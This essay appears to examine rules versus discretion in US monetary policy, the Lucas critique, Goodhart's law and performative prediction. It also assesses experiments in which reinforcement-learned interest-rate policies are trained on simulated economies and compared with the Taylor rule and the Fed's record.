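Average inflation and unemployment are poor measures of a policymaker's skill, because some policymakers inherit a worse economy or have worse luck. Barnichon and Mesters (2024), in *Evaluating Policy Institutions*, give an example of two policymakers who follow the same rule. One works in an economy where inflation is easier to control because it reacts strongly to the output gap. That policymaker has the lower loss but is further from the best result available.

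They therefore measure the gap between the actual loss, which weights inflation and unemployment equally, and the lowest loss the policymaker could have achieved. For each period they estimate how inflation and unemployment moved after five kinds of shock (bank panics, military spending, energy prices, productivity and inflation expectations), given the way the Fed responded. They also estimate the effects of surprise changes in the policy rate. If these effects add together, they can calculate how much more or less the Fed should have moved its rate to keep inflation and unemployment steady. There was no Fed before 1913, so for that period they ask how an imaginary central bank should have moved the three-month Treasury rate, and use large gold discoveries as the surprise changes in policy.

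| Period | Actual loss | Avoidable loss (range) | Average error in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold standard, 1879–1912 | 30.0 | 2.9–17.3 | 0.6 |
| Early Fed, 1913–1941 | 164.0 | 66.1–101 | 0.5 |
| Postwar, 1951–1984 | 18.4 | 3.1–11.0 | 0.7 |
| After Volcker, 1990–2019 | 6.5 | 0.5–2.6 | 0.2 |

The last column gives the average size, in percentage points, of the correction that the policy rate needed after a typical shock. This average hardly changed for a century and then fell by about two thirds. After the bank panics of the interwar years, the Fed raised its rate when it should have cut it. In the postwar period, it barely reacted when people began to expect more inflation. A correction of 1.2 points would have restored the Taylor principle. After 1990, none of the corrections is statistically distinguishable from zero.

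These results don't clearly favour either side. The gold standard was a kind of rule, since it tied the money supply to gold and left nobody to respond to a panic, and its responses were about as poor as those of the discretionary Fed that replaced it. The committee that performed best in the table was not bound by any rule. But the largest source of avoidable loss in that last period, 0.7, was surprise rate changes that the Fed's usual response to the economy does not explain. A fixed program would never depart from its own reaction function in this way, though it could still surprise traders who did not understand it.

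The method also leaves out the problem that Kydland and Prescott described. It evaluates responses to shocks and takes average inflation as given, so a central bank that responded perfectly but ran inflation at 6 percent every year would score well. It doesn't compare the Fed with a Taylor rule either. Barnichon and Mesters returned to the subject in *Has U.S. Monetary Policy Really Improved?*, a New York Fed blog post of 9 November 2026, but the figures here are from the 2024 paper and stop before the pandemic.

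Judgement has done less well since then. Romer and Romer (2026) consider the Fed's policy initially sound in the two years to February 2020. But Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations* (2026) reports five years of above-target inflation since 2021. A July paper from the Cato Institute (2026) blames a particular kind of discretion. It argues that inflation data in September 2025 warranted holding the policy rate or raising it slightly, but the Fed had signalled a cut so firmly that it cut anyway to avoid shocking the markets. In March 2026, no policymaker projected an increase that year, although inflation was well above target, but the Fed raised its rate in September. If Cato is right about 2025, the Fed had given up its flexibility without gaining the benefits of a rule.

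### What a formula leaves out

Defenders of discretion can point to March 2020. In the latest official figures, inflation was a little below 2 percent and unemployment was 3.5 percent, for which the Taylor rule gives a policy rate of around 4 percent. The Fed cut its rate almost to zero within two weeks because its members could see that governments were closing businesses. The first estimate of output for that quarter did not appear until the end of April. A rule could include an exception for emergencies, as Kydland and Prescott suggested, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as an emergency.

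A formula can also give a rate that no central bank can set. People can hold cash, which pays no interest, so they won't accept rates far below zero on their deposits. This limit is called the zero lower bound. If inflation is 0.5 percent and the output gap is −8, the Taylor rule gives −2.25 percent. The formula doesn't include other steps a central bank might then take, such as buying bonds or promising to keep rates low for years. Barnichon and Mesters suspect the lower bound is one reason the Fed's response to the 2008 crisis looks slightly too weak in their estimates.

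Even in ordinary times, people who agree on a formula may disagree on what to put into it. Suppose inflation is 3 percent. With an output gap of zero and Taylor's neutral real rate of 2 percent, the rule gives an interest rate of 5.5 percent. An economist who thinks the neutral rate has fallen to 0.5 percent gets 4 percent, and one who also thinks the output gap is −1 percent gets 3.5 percent. Both the neutral rate and the output gap have to be estimated, so a committee that wanted a particular interest rate could often get it by revising one of the estimates, without breaking the rule.

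Another Cato Institute (2026) commentary, from May, replies that most of the common academic rules give similar recommendations and that nearly all of them beat the Fed's discretion. Similar recommendations do not help much if the dispute is over the rules' inputs. The claim that rules beat discretion is hard to test because it depends on an estimate of how the economy would have behaved under a rule the Fed never followed.

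### The bills that would have bound the Fed

Republicans in Congress proposed a House bill in 2014, and then a successor called the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act, that would have required the Fed to choose a rule for its policy rate and send it to Congress, coefficients included. The Fed would also have had to explain how its rule differed from Taylor's formula, which the bills used as a reference. It could have changed or departed from its rule, but doing so could have led to an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, and to questioning of its chair. The House passed the second bill in November 2015 and a larger financial bill with similar provisions in 2017, but the Senate passed neither.

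Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, told a House committee in 2014 that committing the Fed to a mathematical rule would be a "grave mistake". The Fed objected that no simple rule could take account of everything that matters to the economy, and that a rule would have called for higher rates during the slow recovery from the financial crisis. It also feared that politicians would use the audits to pressure it over individual decisions.

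The Fed had a stronger case against a mechanical rule than against these bills, which let it choose the rule and depart from it. The fear of political pressure is more serious, because time inconsistency gives politicians a reason to press for a little extra output before an election, with the inflation following later. Supporters of rules answer that discretion also protects the Fed from deserved criticism. The Mercatus Center paper argues that discretion lets the chair blame all instability on outside events, whereas under a published rule people could debate whether the rule was at fault.

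The idea has returned under Warsh. The May Cato commentary proposes that the Fed publish an arithmetic rule and that its chair explain any departure to Congress. The Federal Reserve (2026) has told its task forces to consider whether its "analytical tools and policy approaches" could be better.

### Where a learned policy falls

Once training has stopped, a learned policy always gives the same rate for the same data, much as a formula does. But Barro and Gordon (1981), in an earlier version of *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, defined discretion as a rule that "provides no guarantees about the government's future behavior". By that definition, a program that the central bank may retrain or replace at will is still discretion. Kydland and Prescott considered a process close to retraining, in which policymakers estimate a model of the economy, choose the best policy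 for it, and estimate the model again after people have adapted. In most of their examples, this process settled on the inferior policy that discretion produces, but in some it never settled, and the attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable.

Making the program permanent would not be enough either. Suppose that designers train it in the worked economy to minimise each year's loss, with expected inflation as an input that it can't influence. It would learn the policymaker's best response, which works out as

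inflation = 1.2 + 0.8 × expected inflation

This is a fixed rule that anyone can understand. It also leads to 6 percent inflation, the only rate at which expected and actual inflation are equal. A law forbidding the central bank to change the program would commit it to this bad outcome.

A real learned policy would be much harder to understand. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules so that it would be obvious when a policymaker departed from them. A central bank could partly meet that aim by publishing its program, so that anyone could run it on the official data and check that the bank had set the resulting rate. But a firm negotiating a three-year wage contract needs to know how the bank will respond to conditions that haven't arisen yet. In the Taylor rule, which researchers commonly use as a benchmark for learned policies, the response to a point of inflation is always 1.5 points.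 In a neural network with thousands of parameters, it might be 1.8 points in a boom and 0.7 in a slump, and people could only find out by testing one combination of conditions after another. Even if the bank sent Congress every coefficient, as the 2015 bill would have required, members might still be unable to tell whether the network obeyed the Taylor principle.

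## Why might a policy that worked on past data fail once it is in use?

A learned policy could fail even if the central bank published it and everyone understood it. The program would have learned how the economy behaved while people expected the old policy, and that behaviour can change once they expect the new one. Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 against economists who fitted equations to past data, ran different policies through the equations and compared the results, much as designers of a learned policy do in a simulator. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, he held that such comparisons "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about what a different policy would do.

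### Decisions depend on the policy people expect

The economists Lucas criticised described the economy with equations of the form

next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, coefficients, chance)

Policy here means what the government chooses, such as interest rates and tax rates. The coefficients measure how strongly households and firms respond to their circumstances, for example how much of an extra dollar of income a household spends. Economists estimated the coefficients from past data, put a new policy into F and calculated its effects. That calculation is valid only if the coefficients stay the same when the policy changes.

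Lucas argued that the estimated coefficients in an economic model generally won't stay the same when policy changes, because they summarise decisions that people make with the future in mind. A household decides what to spend partly by what it expects to earn, and a firm decides whether to build a factory partly by the taxes it expects to pay. An estimated coefficient therefore reflects both fairly fixed traits, such as how much a machine can produce or how patient people are, and people's beliefs about the policy in force when statisticians collected the data. A new policy changes those beliefs, which changes the coefficient.

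Lucas argued that even an economist who knew the old coefficients exactly would get the effects of the new policy wrong.

Lucas's example of a tax credit for investment suggests how large the error can be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how such credits affect firms' spending on equipment, treating each tax change as permanent. But a firm that expects a credit to disappear next year has an extra reason to buy its machines now. Lucas calculated that if a credit was typically off for five years and then on for one, switching it on would raise the amount of capital firms wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. He thought more realistic delays would lower this ratio somewhat. Here the standard method understated the policy's effect, so its errors don't always make a policy look better than it is.

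For the same reason, a model can forecast well but give bad policy advice. As long as policy stays the same, a coefficient that includes people's beliefs about policy is the right one to forecast with, and Lucas expected forecasts to keep improving. The European Central Bank's inflation model can forecast without separating people's traits from their beliefs, but a program that chooses the interest rate has to separate them. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a model could choose the rate well.

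### The Phillips curve

The most important relationship for monetary policy was the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. Most of the large economic models of the early 1970s implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Lucas built a small model economy to show how the curve could appear in the data even though higher inflation could not permanently lower unemployment.

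In his model, sellers work in many separate markets. Each one sees the price of its own product but learns only later what happened to prices elsewhere. If only its own price has risen, the seller gains by producing more. If all prices have risen together, it gains nothing. Since it can't tell which has happened, it attributes part of any surprise to its own market:

share = relative price variance / (relative price variance + general price variance)

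Relative price variance measures how much prices in different markets move apart, and general price variance measures how far the overall price level strays from what people expected. Averaged over all markets, production then follows

output gap = share × β × (inflation − expected inflation)

where β measures how readily sellers change production when their own price changes. Suppose that the two variances are equal, so the share is one half, and that β is 4. The output gap is then twice the surprise in inflation, which is the first equation of the worked economy in the debate over rules, turned round.

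In years when everyone expects 2 percent inflation, the data will show that 3 percent inflation goes with 2 percent more output. A government might decide to run 3 percent inflation permanently to keep the extra output. But once sellers expect 3 percent, that rate no longer surprises them and the extra output disappears. The statisticians correctly measured the output that went with each inflation rate, but only for years when people expected 2 percent.

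Policy can also change the slope. If the new policy makes inflation erratic enough to triple the general price variance, the share falls from a half to a quarter, because sellers now attribute most of each price rise to general inflation. Each point of surprise inflation then raises output by one point instead of two.

### A program trained while expectations stayed at 2 percent

The same mistake is easy to reproduce with a learned policy. This example and the next use invented numbers for illustration.

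Designers train a program on data from the worked economy, taken from years when people always expected 2 percent inflation and output moved up and down around its sustainable level. In those data,

inflation = 2 + 0.5 × output gap

The loss function is the same as before, with targets of 2 percent for both inflation and the output gap. The program finds the best point on this apparently stable trade-off, an output gap of 1.6 percent with inflation of 2.8 percent. The designers may have tested the program on years of data they had held back, the usual safeguard in machine learning. The program would pass this test, because people expected 2 percent inflation in those years too.

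The central bank now starts using the program and does not retrain it. People expect inflation each year to be the same as the year before.

| Year | Expected inflation | Program's forecast | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 16.2 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 64.2 |

The first year goes exactly as forecast, so a one-year trial would have succeeded. After that, inflation under the frozen program rises by 0.8 percentage points a year without limit. The discretionary policymaker in the same economy also let inflation rise, but responded to rising expectations by giving up some output each year, so inflation levelled off at 6 percent. The frozen program passes 6 percent in its sixth year.

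Giving the program a survey of expected inflation as an extra input would not have helped. The survey always read 2 percent in the training data, so the program could not have learned from it how changes in expected inflation affect actual inflation. The true equation, in which inflation rises one-for-one with expected inflation, fits those data perfectly, but so does one in which expected inflation has no effect. With the right constant, even an equation in which higher expected inflation lowers actual inflation would fit.

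The example makes the program's task easier by letting it choose the output gap directly. A real central bank sets an interest rate, and a program that kept the rate constant while expected inflation rose would break the Taylor principle and make inflation speed up.

### A sound objective and a weak response

The policy in that example fails partly because its loss function sets an output target higher than the economy can sustain. The next program gives equal weight to two targets that few central bankers would dispute, 2 percent inflation and an output gap of zero.

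The system's training data come from a central bank with a long record of responding firmly to inflation. Whenever a shock pushes inflation above the target, the bank raises its interest rate enough to lower output by about 1 percent for one year. Firms and unions expect this and don't build the higher inflation into their prices and wages, so only 10 percent of the excess carries over into the next year. The size of the bank's response varies a little between shocks, but inflation fades just as fast after the milder responses because people trust the bank either way.

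A program trained on this record will learn that raising the rate lowers output and does nothing to make inflation fade, so it will learn to respond weakly. It does well at first because people still expect a firm response. Then they notice the change and start building past inflation into their wages and prices, and 80 percent of any excess inflation carries over. The table tracks a 3-point shock in each case.

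| Years after the shock | Excess inflation, 10% carries over | Excess inflation, 80% carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 1.5 |
| 4 | close to 0 | 1.2 |
| All years added up | 3.3 | 15.0 |

Under the loss function, the old bank's firm response had a loss of 10.1 per shock, with 9.1 from inflation and 1 from lost output. On the training data, the program would appear to avoid the lost output and reduce the loss to 9.1. Once the public has adapted, the program's loss is 25.

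Whether the program was wrong depends on how strongly the public reacts. If the carry-over had risen only to 30 percent, the loss would have been 9.9, and the weak response would have been a slight improvement. The program does worse than the old bank once about a third of each year's excess inflation carries over. The example also exaggerates the program's error by assuming that higher rates work only through the public's beliefs. In a real economy they also reduce demand, so a program would underestimate the benefit of raising them rather than miss it entirely.

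### Other reasons for failure

A learned policy can also fail because the economy changes for reasons unrelated to the policy. Lucas acknowledged this in a footnote, giving technology as an example, and AI may now be causing such a change. Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher* describes a paper in which four economists at the Bank for International Settlements warn that AI affects supply and demand at once. Building data centres adds to demand now, while higher productivity would add to supply and should hold down inflation. AI could also shift the neutral interest rate and the level of unemployment that the economy can sustain. Simone Lenzu of the New York Fed adds that AI may change how shocks affect inflation, so central banks may have to revise both their estimates of these benchmarks and the methods they use to make them.

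Suppose a program has learned from its data that the neutral real rate is 0.5 percent, and an investment boom then raises that rate to 1.5 percent. With inflation at 2 percent and output at its sustainable level, the program will set a rate of 2.5 percent when it should set 3.5 percent. A human committee could make the same mistake. The neutral rate would have risen whoever was setting policy, so newer data would gradually correct the program's estimate.

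A badly specified objective is a different fault, and better data can't repair it. Designers could have prevented the rise in inflation under the frozen program by changing its output target from 2 to zero. Even with the same mistaken view of the economy, the program would then have chosen 2 percent inflation and an output gap of zero, and people would have gone on expecting 2 percent inflation. The weak-response program has no comparable number to change, because its objective was sound and only its view of the economy was wrong.

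Objectives can be harder to write down in a central bank's other work. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, consider the worst case for AI to be an objective that nobody knows in advance and the system can't learn. Their example is a financial crisis, when governments often decide what to save only after the crisis has begun. This is less of a problem for interest-rate policy, which has a published inflation target and frequent decisions.

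The causes of a failure can be hard to tell apart. If inflation comes in 0.8 points above the program's forecast, oil may have become more expensive, AI investment may have raised demand, or people may have stopped believing in the inflation target. Machine-learning researchers call any such change in the data "drift". *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) separates drift with outside causes, such as an ageing population in medicine, from drift that the model itself causes. In its example of the second kind, a hospital model predicts which patients will have to return. Staff give those patients extra care, fewer of them return, and the pattern that the model learned no longer holds. The distinction matters when a central bank updates its program, because an update made to follow an outside change also changes the policy that people are responding to.

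### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart reached a similar conclusion from experience at about the same time as Lucas. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the growth of the money supply to control inflation. Each country chose, from several measures of money, the one that had had the most stable relationship with national income. As Goodhart recalls in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and the breakdown was usually worst for the measure the country had chosen. He remarked at a conference in Sydney that a pattern in past data tends to break down once officials use it "for control purposes".

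Goodhart calls this remark a throwaway line based on limited observation, whereas Lucas had a theory. But the remark adds a warning about selection, because a country that looks for the most reliable relationship and then bases policy on it may cause that relationship to break down. Training selects in much the same way, by searching past data for whatever regularities give the lowest loss. The weak-response program relied on one of the steadiest regularities in its data, that inflation shocks faded quickly.

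Lucas's argument concerns only how the public adapts, but Goodhart also observed that officials who set a target want to show they have met it, and may overlook manipulation that helps them claim success.

People now apply the law far beyond monetary policy, often in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. This broad use can hide differences that matter here. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, identify four mechanisms:

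- Picking the option with the highest score tends to pick errors in the score as well as real quality.
- Pushing a measure to an extreme can take it outside the range in which it was reliable.
- The regulator's own action can break the link between the measure and the goal. Building many windmills on a site, for example, can change the wind speeds that made the site attractive.
- Other people can respond in pursuit of their own goals.

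Only the last of these depends on people reacting to the policy. A program that scores well because of an error in its simulator is an example of the first, and it would fail even if the public never learned that the central bank had adopted it. The unions in the worked economy are an example of the last, although they only want to protect the value of their wages, not to harm the central bank.

### Performative prediction

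The computer science paper *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the problem a general mathematical form. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning takes the data as fixed and looks for the model with the lowest average loss on them. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. They wrote about predictions, but a policy fits the same formula. If D(p) stands for the data that the economy produces while policy p is in use, the quantity to minimise is

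performative risk of p = average loss of p on D(p)

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, split this quantity in two. The first part is the new model's loss on the old data, and the second is the change in that loss when the new model's own data replace them. For the weak-response program, measured per shock, the split is

25 = 9.1 + 15.9

Training on past data minimises the 9.1 and leaves out the 15.9. Goodhart's law implies that something like the 15.9 may exist, and Lucas explains why it does, but neither provides a general quantity for a training procedure to minimise. This is one reason to accept the view in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that performative prediction is more than a restatement of Goodhart's law.

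A policy can also look right on its own data and still be a bad choice. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is the best one for the data it produces. In the worked economy, the discretionary policymaker's choice of 6 percent inflation is stable in this sense. Given that people expect 6 percent, no other choice would do better that year, although a binding commitment to 2 percent would have had a much lower loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because nothing people hear there challenges what they already believe. Accurate forecasts don't rule out a bad choice either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can meet a demanding standard of accuracy on the outcomes it helps to cause and still have the highest possible performative risk.

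Economists had asked much earlier whether a public forecast could come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would turn out wrong because it would change what people did. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast will come true if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps and both stay within fixed limits. Under the frozen program, inflation has no such limits because it is always 0.8 points above whatever people expect, so any forecast that everyone believed would be too low. If the central bank forecast 2.8 percent, inflation would be 3.6 percent, and if it forecast 3.6 percent, inflation would be 4.4 percent.

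That case also falls outside the basic version of performative prediction, which assumes that a policy produces the same data whenever it is in use. Under the frozen program, inflation is 2.8 percent in the first year and 10 percent in the tenth. Monetary policy also differs from the field's usual examples. A bank's credit model makes a separate prediction about each borrower, while a central bank sets one interest rate that affects everyone.

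### Why more of the old data does not help

A longer record of the old policy would make the estimates in both illustrations more precise but no more useful. Ten thousand years of data with expected inflation at 2 percent would still not show what happens when people expect 4 percent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue more generally that data collected under one model may contain no information about how another would perform once in use.

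Cleaner data don't prevent a policy from failing once it is in use. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, study a model that statisticians train on honest data and then apply to people who can alter their answers at some cost. The model's predictions are biased. Hennessy and Goodhart can correct the bias, but only by using the cost of altering an answer, a fact about how people would behave under the new model.

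A central bank has many quarters of data to learn from but few changes of policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an interest-rate policy that Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer trained in a model of the American economy fitted to quarterly data from the third quarter of 1987 to the second quarter of 2007. Those 80 quarters include many shocks. But Alan Greenspan chaired the Fed for most of the period, so the data contain very little evidence of how people respond when the Fed changes the way it reacts to shocks. Danielsson and Uthemann describe a similar scarcity in financial regulation, since a typical rich country has a systemic crisis only one year in 43.

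A central bank could try to get the missing evidence by departing from its usual policy a little at a time. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains why economists consider small departures fairly safe to analyse with old estimates. People would take a long time to notice them, so their behaviour would stay the same. Large or systematic departures would alert people and make the old estimates invalid. Small departures therefore can't reveal the reaction that matters most, which is how people behave once they notice the change. The weak-response program's designers could test slightly weaker responses for years and find each time that inflation faded as quickly as before. Lucas had already rejected the idea that slow reactions make the problem unimportant. Some reactions are immediate, as when people learn that a tax is temporary, and reactions that take years still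 do damage when they occur.

Data from different policies would help. A program also trained on data from the 1970s, or from countries whose central banks responded weakly to inflation, would have examples of shocks that persisted. Lucas thought economists should estimate how the coefficients themselves vary with policy. His Phillips-curve model predicts that surprise inflation adds less to output where the general price level is harder to predict, and such data can test this. But it is hard to isolate the effect of policy, because the 1970s differed from later decades in many ways besides the Fed's behaviour, and countries also differ from one another in many ways.

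Surveys of what people expect would also help if they covered periods when expectations moved. A few years of using the frozen program would provide such a period. By the third year, expected inflation would have risen from 2.0 to 2.8 and then 3.6 percent, and actual inflation would have risen with it point for point. But the central bank would have had to let inflation reach 4.4 percent to get this information.

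Using a program is therefore also an experiment. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as a causal intervention, like giving a drug. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) considers a job centre in Bavaria that uses predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and finds a trade-off between acting on the predictions and learning from the results. The more people the centre sends for training, the weaker the guarantee that what its model learns from them will hold for the wider population.

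Lucas thought that the way a government introduces a policy affects how well economists can predict people's response to it. If officials announce a rule that people understand, economists have some hope of forecasting the response from past experience with other rules. If policy changes through a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people notice the change slowly and may at first mistake it for random noise, so their response becomes unpredictable. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

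## How have learned interest-rate policies done in experiments?

Some researchers have tested learned interest-rate policies by training a program in a simulated economy and comparing its loss with that of a formula or of the Fed. Others have a group of language models act as the Fed's committee and count how often the models choose the same rate as the Fed. Most of these experiments have no equivalent of Lucas's advice that the government share its policy plans with the public, because the simulated public has no beliefs about policy.

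Few researchers have used reinforcement learning to derive rules for monetary policy. Flak (2025) trained a program to set policy at the University of St Gallen, and in the draft, *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy*, cited only one earlier paper that had derived rules this way. That was *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, a Bundesbank discussion paper by Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021). Their experiment is still the most informative, because they also tested some of their rules on a simulated public that reacts.

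### Training a policy on 80 quarters

Hinterlang and Tänzer fitted two equations to their 80 quarters of American data, which run from 1987 to mid-2007. They stopped there because the Fed responded to the financial crisis partly by buying bonds, which their program couldn't do. One equation gives the output gap and the other gives inflation, each from recent values of both and of the policy rate. In the linear version, the output equation is

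output gap = 0.38 + 0.91 × last quarter's gap − 0.14 × last quarter's inflation + 0.27 × last quarter's rate − 0.29 × the rate two quarters ago

plus a random shock. They also fitted a version in which small neural networks replace the two linear equations, so that a rate change can have one effect in a boom and another in a slump. The neural version fits the data better, with an average squared error about 25 percent lower.

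The program's reward each quarter is

reward = −0.5 × (inflation − 2)² − 0.5 × (output gap)²

with an extra penalty for misses of more than two points. This puts equal weight on inflation and output, or w = 1 in the loss function. Hinterlang and Tänzer note that equal weight on inflation and unemployment would give the output gap only a quarter as much weight, because unemployment moves about half as much as output. They kept the larger weight because other research had found that it improved welfare in a structural model.

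Training uses two neural networks. The actor turns inflation and the output gap into a policy rate, which can't go below zero. The critic estimates how much reward will eventually follow from a given rate in given conditions. Each simulated quarter has four steps:

1. The actor proposes a rate, and the procedure adds random noise so that it also tries rates the actor would not have chosen.
2. The fitted equations produce the next quarter's inflation and output gap, and the reward follows from those.
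3. The procedure stores the result, picks 64 stored quarters at random, and adjusts the critic so that its estimates agree better with the rewards in them.
4. It adjusts the actor towards rates that the critic scores more highly.

Each simulated history starts from conditions in a real quarter and lasts up to 50 quarters. After 500 histories, Hinterlang and Tänzer chose the version of the actor that came closest to the targets in the long run.

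To compare policies, they replayed the years from 1987 to 2007. They calculated each quarter's shocks, the parts of inflation and output that the equations could not explain, and then ran the equations again with the same shocks and a different policy.

### The simulated economy matters more than the learner

The table gives the loss under each policy in the two simulated economies. The last column, from a separate test in structural models, shows how much inflation and output varied compared with how much they varied under the Taylor rule. The balanced-approach rule doubles the Taylor rule's weight on the output gap. The inflation-tilting rule raises the policy rate by 2 points for each point of inflation, compared with 1.5 under the Taylor rule.

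| Policy | Loss, linear economy | Loss, neural economy | Variability in structural models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fed's actual record | 1.91 | 1.91 | – |
| Taylor rule | 1.96 | 7.36 | 1.00 |
| Inflation-tilting rule | 1.93 | 4.41 | 0.85 |
| Balanced-approach rule | 2.21 | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| Linear rule learned in the linear economy | 1.80 | – | 0.88 |
| Same, also using last quarter's data | 1.87 | – | 0.79 |
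| Linear rule learned in the neural economy | – | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Same, also using last quarter's data | – | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| Nonlinear rule learned in the neural economy | – | 1.04 | not tested |
| Same, also using last quarter's data | – | 1.08 | not tested |

Hinterlang and Tänzer's main results come from their neural economy, where learned linear rules reduced the loss by over 35 percent and nonlinear ones by over 43 percent, compared with the Fed's actual record. The balanced-approach formula reduced it by 32 percent there without any learning. In the linear economy, the best learned rule reduced the loss by only 6 percent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the 2024 revision of their paper as cutting the loss by more than 35 percent against common Taylor-style rules as well as the actual rate. But in the 2021 results, the learned linear rules beat the balanced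 approach by only 4 to 9 percent.

The learned rules also differ greatly, although the data, the goals and the algorithm were the same. With inflation at 2 percent and an output gap of zero, the simplest rule from the linear economy sets a policy rate of 6.2 percent, and its counterpart from the neural economy sets 3.6 percent. If an oil shock pushes inflation to 4 percent, the rates rise to 11.3 and 6.3 percent respectively. The Taylor rule gives 4 percent in normal conditions and 7 percent after the shock.

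At least one of the simulated economies must badly misrepresent the effects of interest rates, and there are signs that both do. In the linear economy, the learned rules kept rates higher on average than the Fed did, which led to lower inflation and higher output. The two fitted equations imply that, in the long run, a rate that is permanently one point higher lowers inflation by about 0.35 points and raises output by about 0.36. Hardly any economist believes that higher interest rates raise output. The Fed probably raised its rate when it saw strong growth coming, so high rates preceded high output in the data. A program trained on equations like these can therefore learn a policy that relies on high rates to raise output.

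The neural economy is odd in a different way, because a higher interest rate raises inflation when output is below its sustainable level. Hinterlang and Tänzer trace the pattern to the 1990s, when inflation fell while output recovered, partly because computers were getting cheaper. The pattern explains the Taylor rule's very poor score. Around 1990, the rule sets a higher rate than the balanced approach because it gives the slump less weight. The higher rate raises inflation, which then reduces output further.

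The nonlinear rule behaves strangely when inflation is above target and output is above its sustainable level. It then sets a lower interest rate than it would if output were at that level. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that training may never have covered such conditions, since inflation in their data never exceeded 4.2 percent. US inflation was far higher than that in 2022.

### A public that cannot notice the change

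These problems would exist even if people never reacted to a new policy. Another problem is the one described in the Lucas critique: the simulated public keeps behaving as it did under Greenspan, whatever the program does. Even if the program failed to respond to inflation for fifty simulated quarters, firms in the simulation would not expect higher inflation as a result.

Hinterlang and Tänzer state this assumption and say that rational expectations could alter their results, but they expect the effect of the Lucas critique to be "rather small". They argue that the Fed was already implicitly targeting inflation throughout the period they study, so the learned rules serve the same goals by slightly different means. They add that people may adapt only slowly.

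That defence would be stronger if the learned rules were close to what the Fed did. The public would easily notice a rule that sets the interest rate at 11.3 percent when inflation is 4 percent, or one that lowers the rate in a boom. Keeping the same goals is not enough either, because the public changed its behaviour under the weak-response program described earlier, even though that program kept the 2 percent target.

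Hinterlang and Tänzer also advise central banks to re-estimate the simulated economy regularly to capture changes in behaviour. This would eventually correct some errors, but only after the public had reacted. Regular re-estimation also resembles the cycle of estimating and re-optimising that Kydland and Prescott examined, which settled on an inferior policy in most of their examples.

### Trying the rules on a public that reacts

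Hinterlang and Tänzer ran a test that the Lucas critique does not undermine, using eleven structural models that other economists had built. Some include banks or housing markets, and one covers several economies. In most of the models, people look ahead and take the central bank's rule into account. Hinterlang and Tänzer point out one exception, a simple model in which people look only at the past. They replaced each model's policy rule with one of their own, solved for the behaviour that would follow, and calculated how much inflation and output would vary in the long run.

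In the structural models, three of the four learned rules tested made the economy steadier than the Taylor rule did. The fourth had the lowest loss of the linear rules in the neural economy, which can't react to a change of rule. Its loss there was 1.18, against 7.36 for the Taylor rule, but in the structural models inflation and output varied 11 percent more under it than under the Taylor rule.

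The version of that rule that also uses last quarter's data did much better. It was the only one of the learned rules and the three standard formulas that beat the Taylor rule on both inflation and output. This is the best evidence so far that a policy can learn from past data and still work when the public adjusts to it. The improvement was 19 percent, compared with 45 percent for a rule of the same form that Hinterlang and Tänzer tuned separately to each model.

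Hinterlang and Tänzer could not test the nonlinear rules this way, because the structural models are linear or linearised. They dropped the limit that keeps the policy rate from falling below zero for the same reason. The reduction of over 43 percent therefore comes only from a model economy that could not respond to the new rule. The test also assumes that people understand the new rule from the start, so it leaves out the years they would spend learning it.

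### Other simulators and other learners

Flak's simulated public can change its expectations, but only in response to past events. The simulator is a small nonlinear economy calibrated to American data. Expectations are more firmly anchored at some times than at others, which changes the trade-off between inflation and output. The program's policy is a neural network, and its reward falls when inflation misses its target, output departs from its sustainable level, or the policy rate moves abruptly.

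As a check, Flak first ran the program in a purely linear economy, where it learned a variant of the Taylor rule. In the full simulator, the program's expected loss was 10 to 50 percent lower than that of standard Taylor rules, depending on the setting. It could beat them even when it observed only inflation and the output gap, with no information about the neutral real rate.

The program tended to keep interest rates higher than Taylor's formula would, and output slightly below its sustainable level. Flak suggests that this may be insurance against sudden outbreaks of inflation. If so, the program learned something that the weak-response program could not, because its simulator included the risk that people might stop expecting inflation to stay stable. The right amount of insurance still depends on how easily this happens in the simulator, and past data contain few examples of it.

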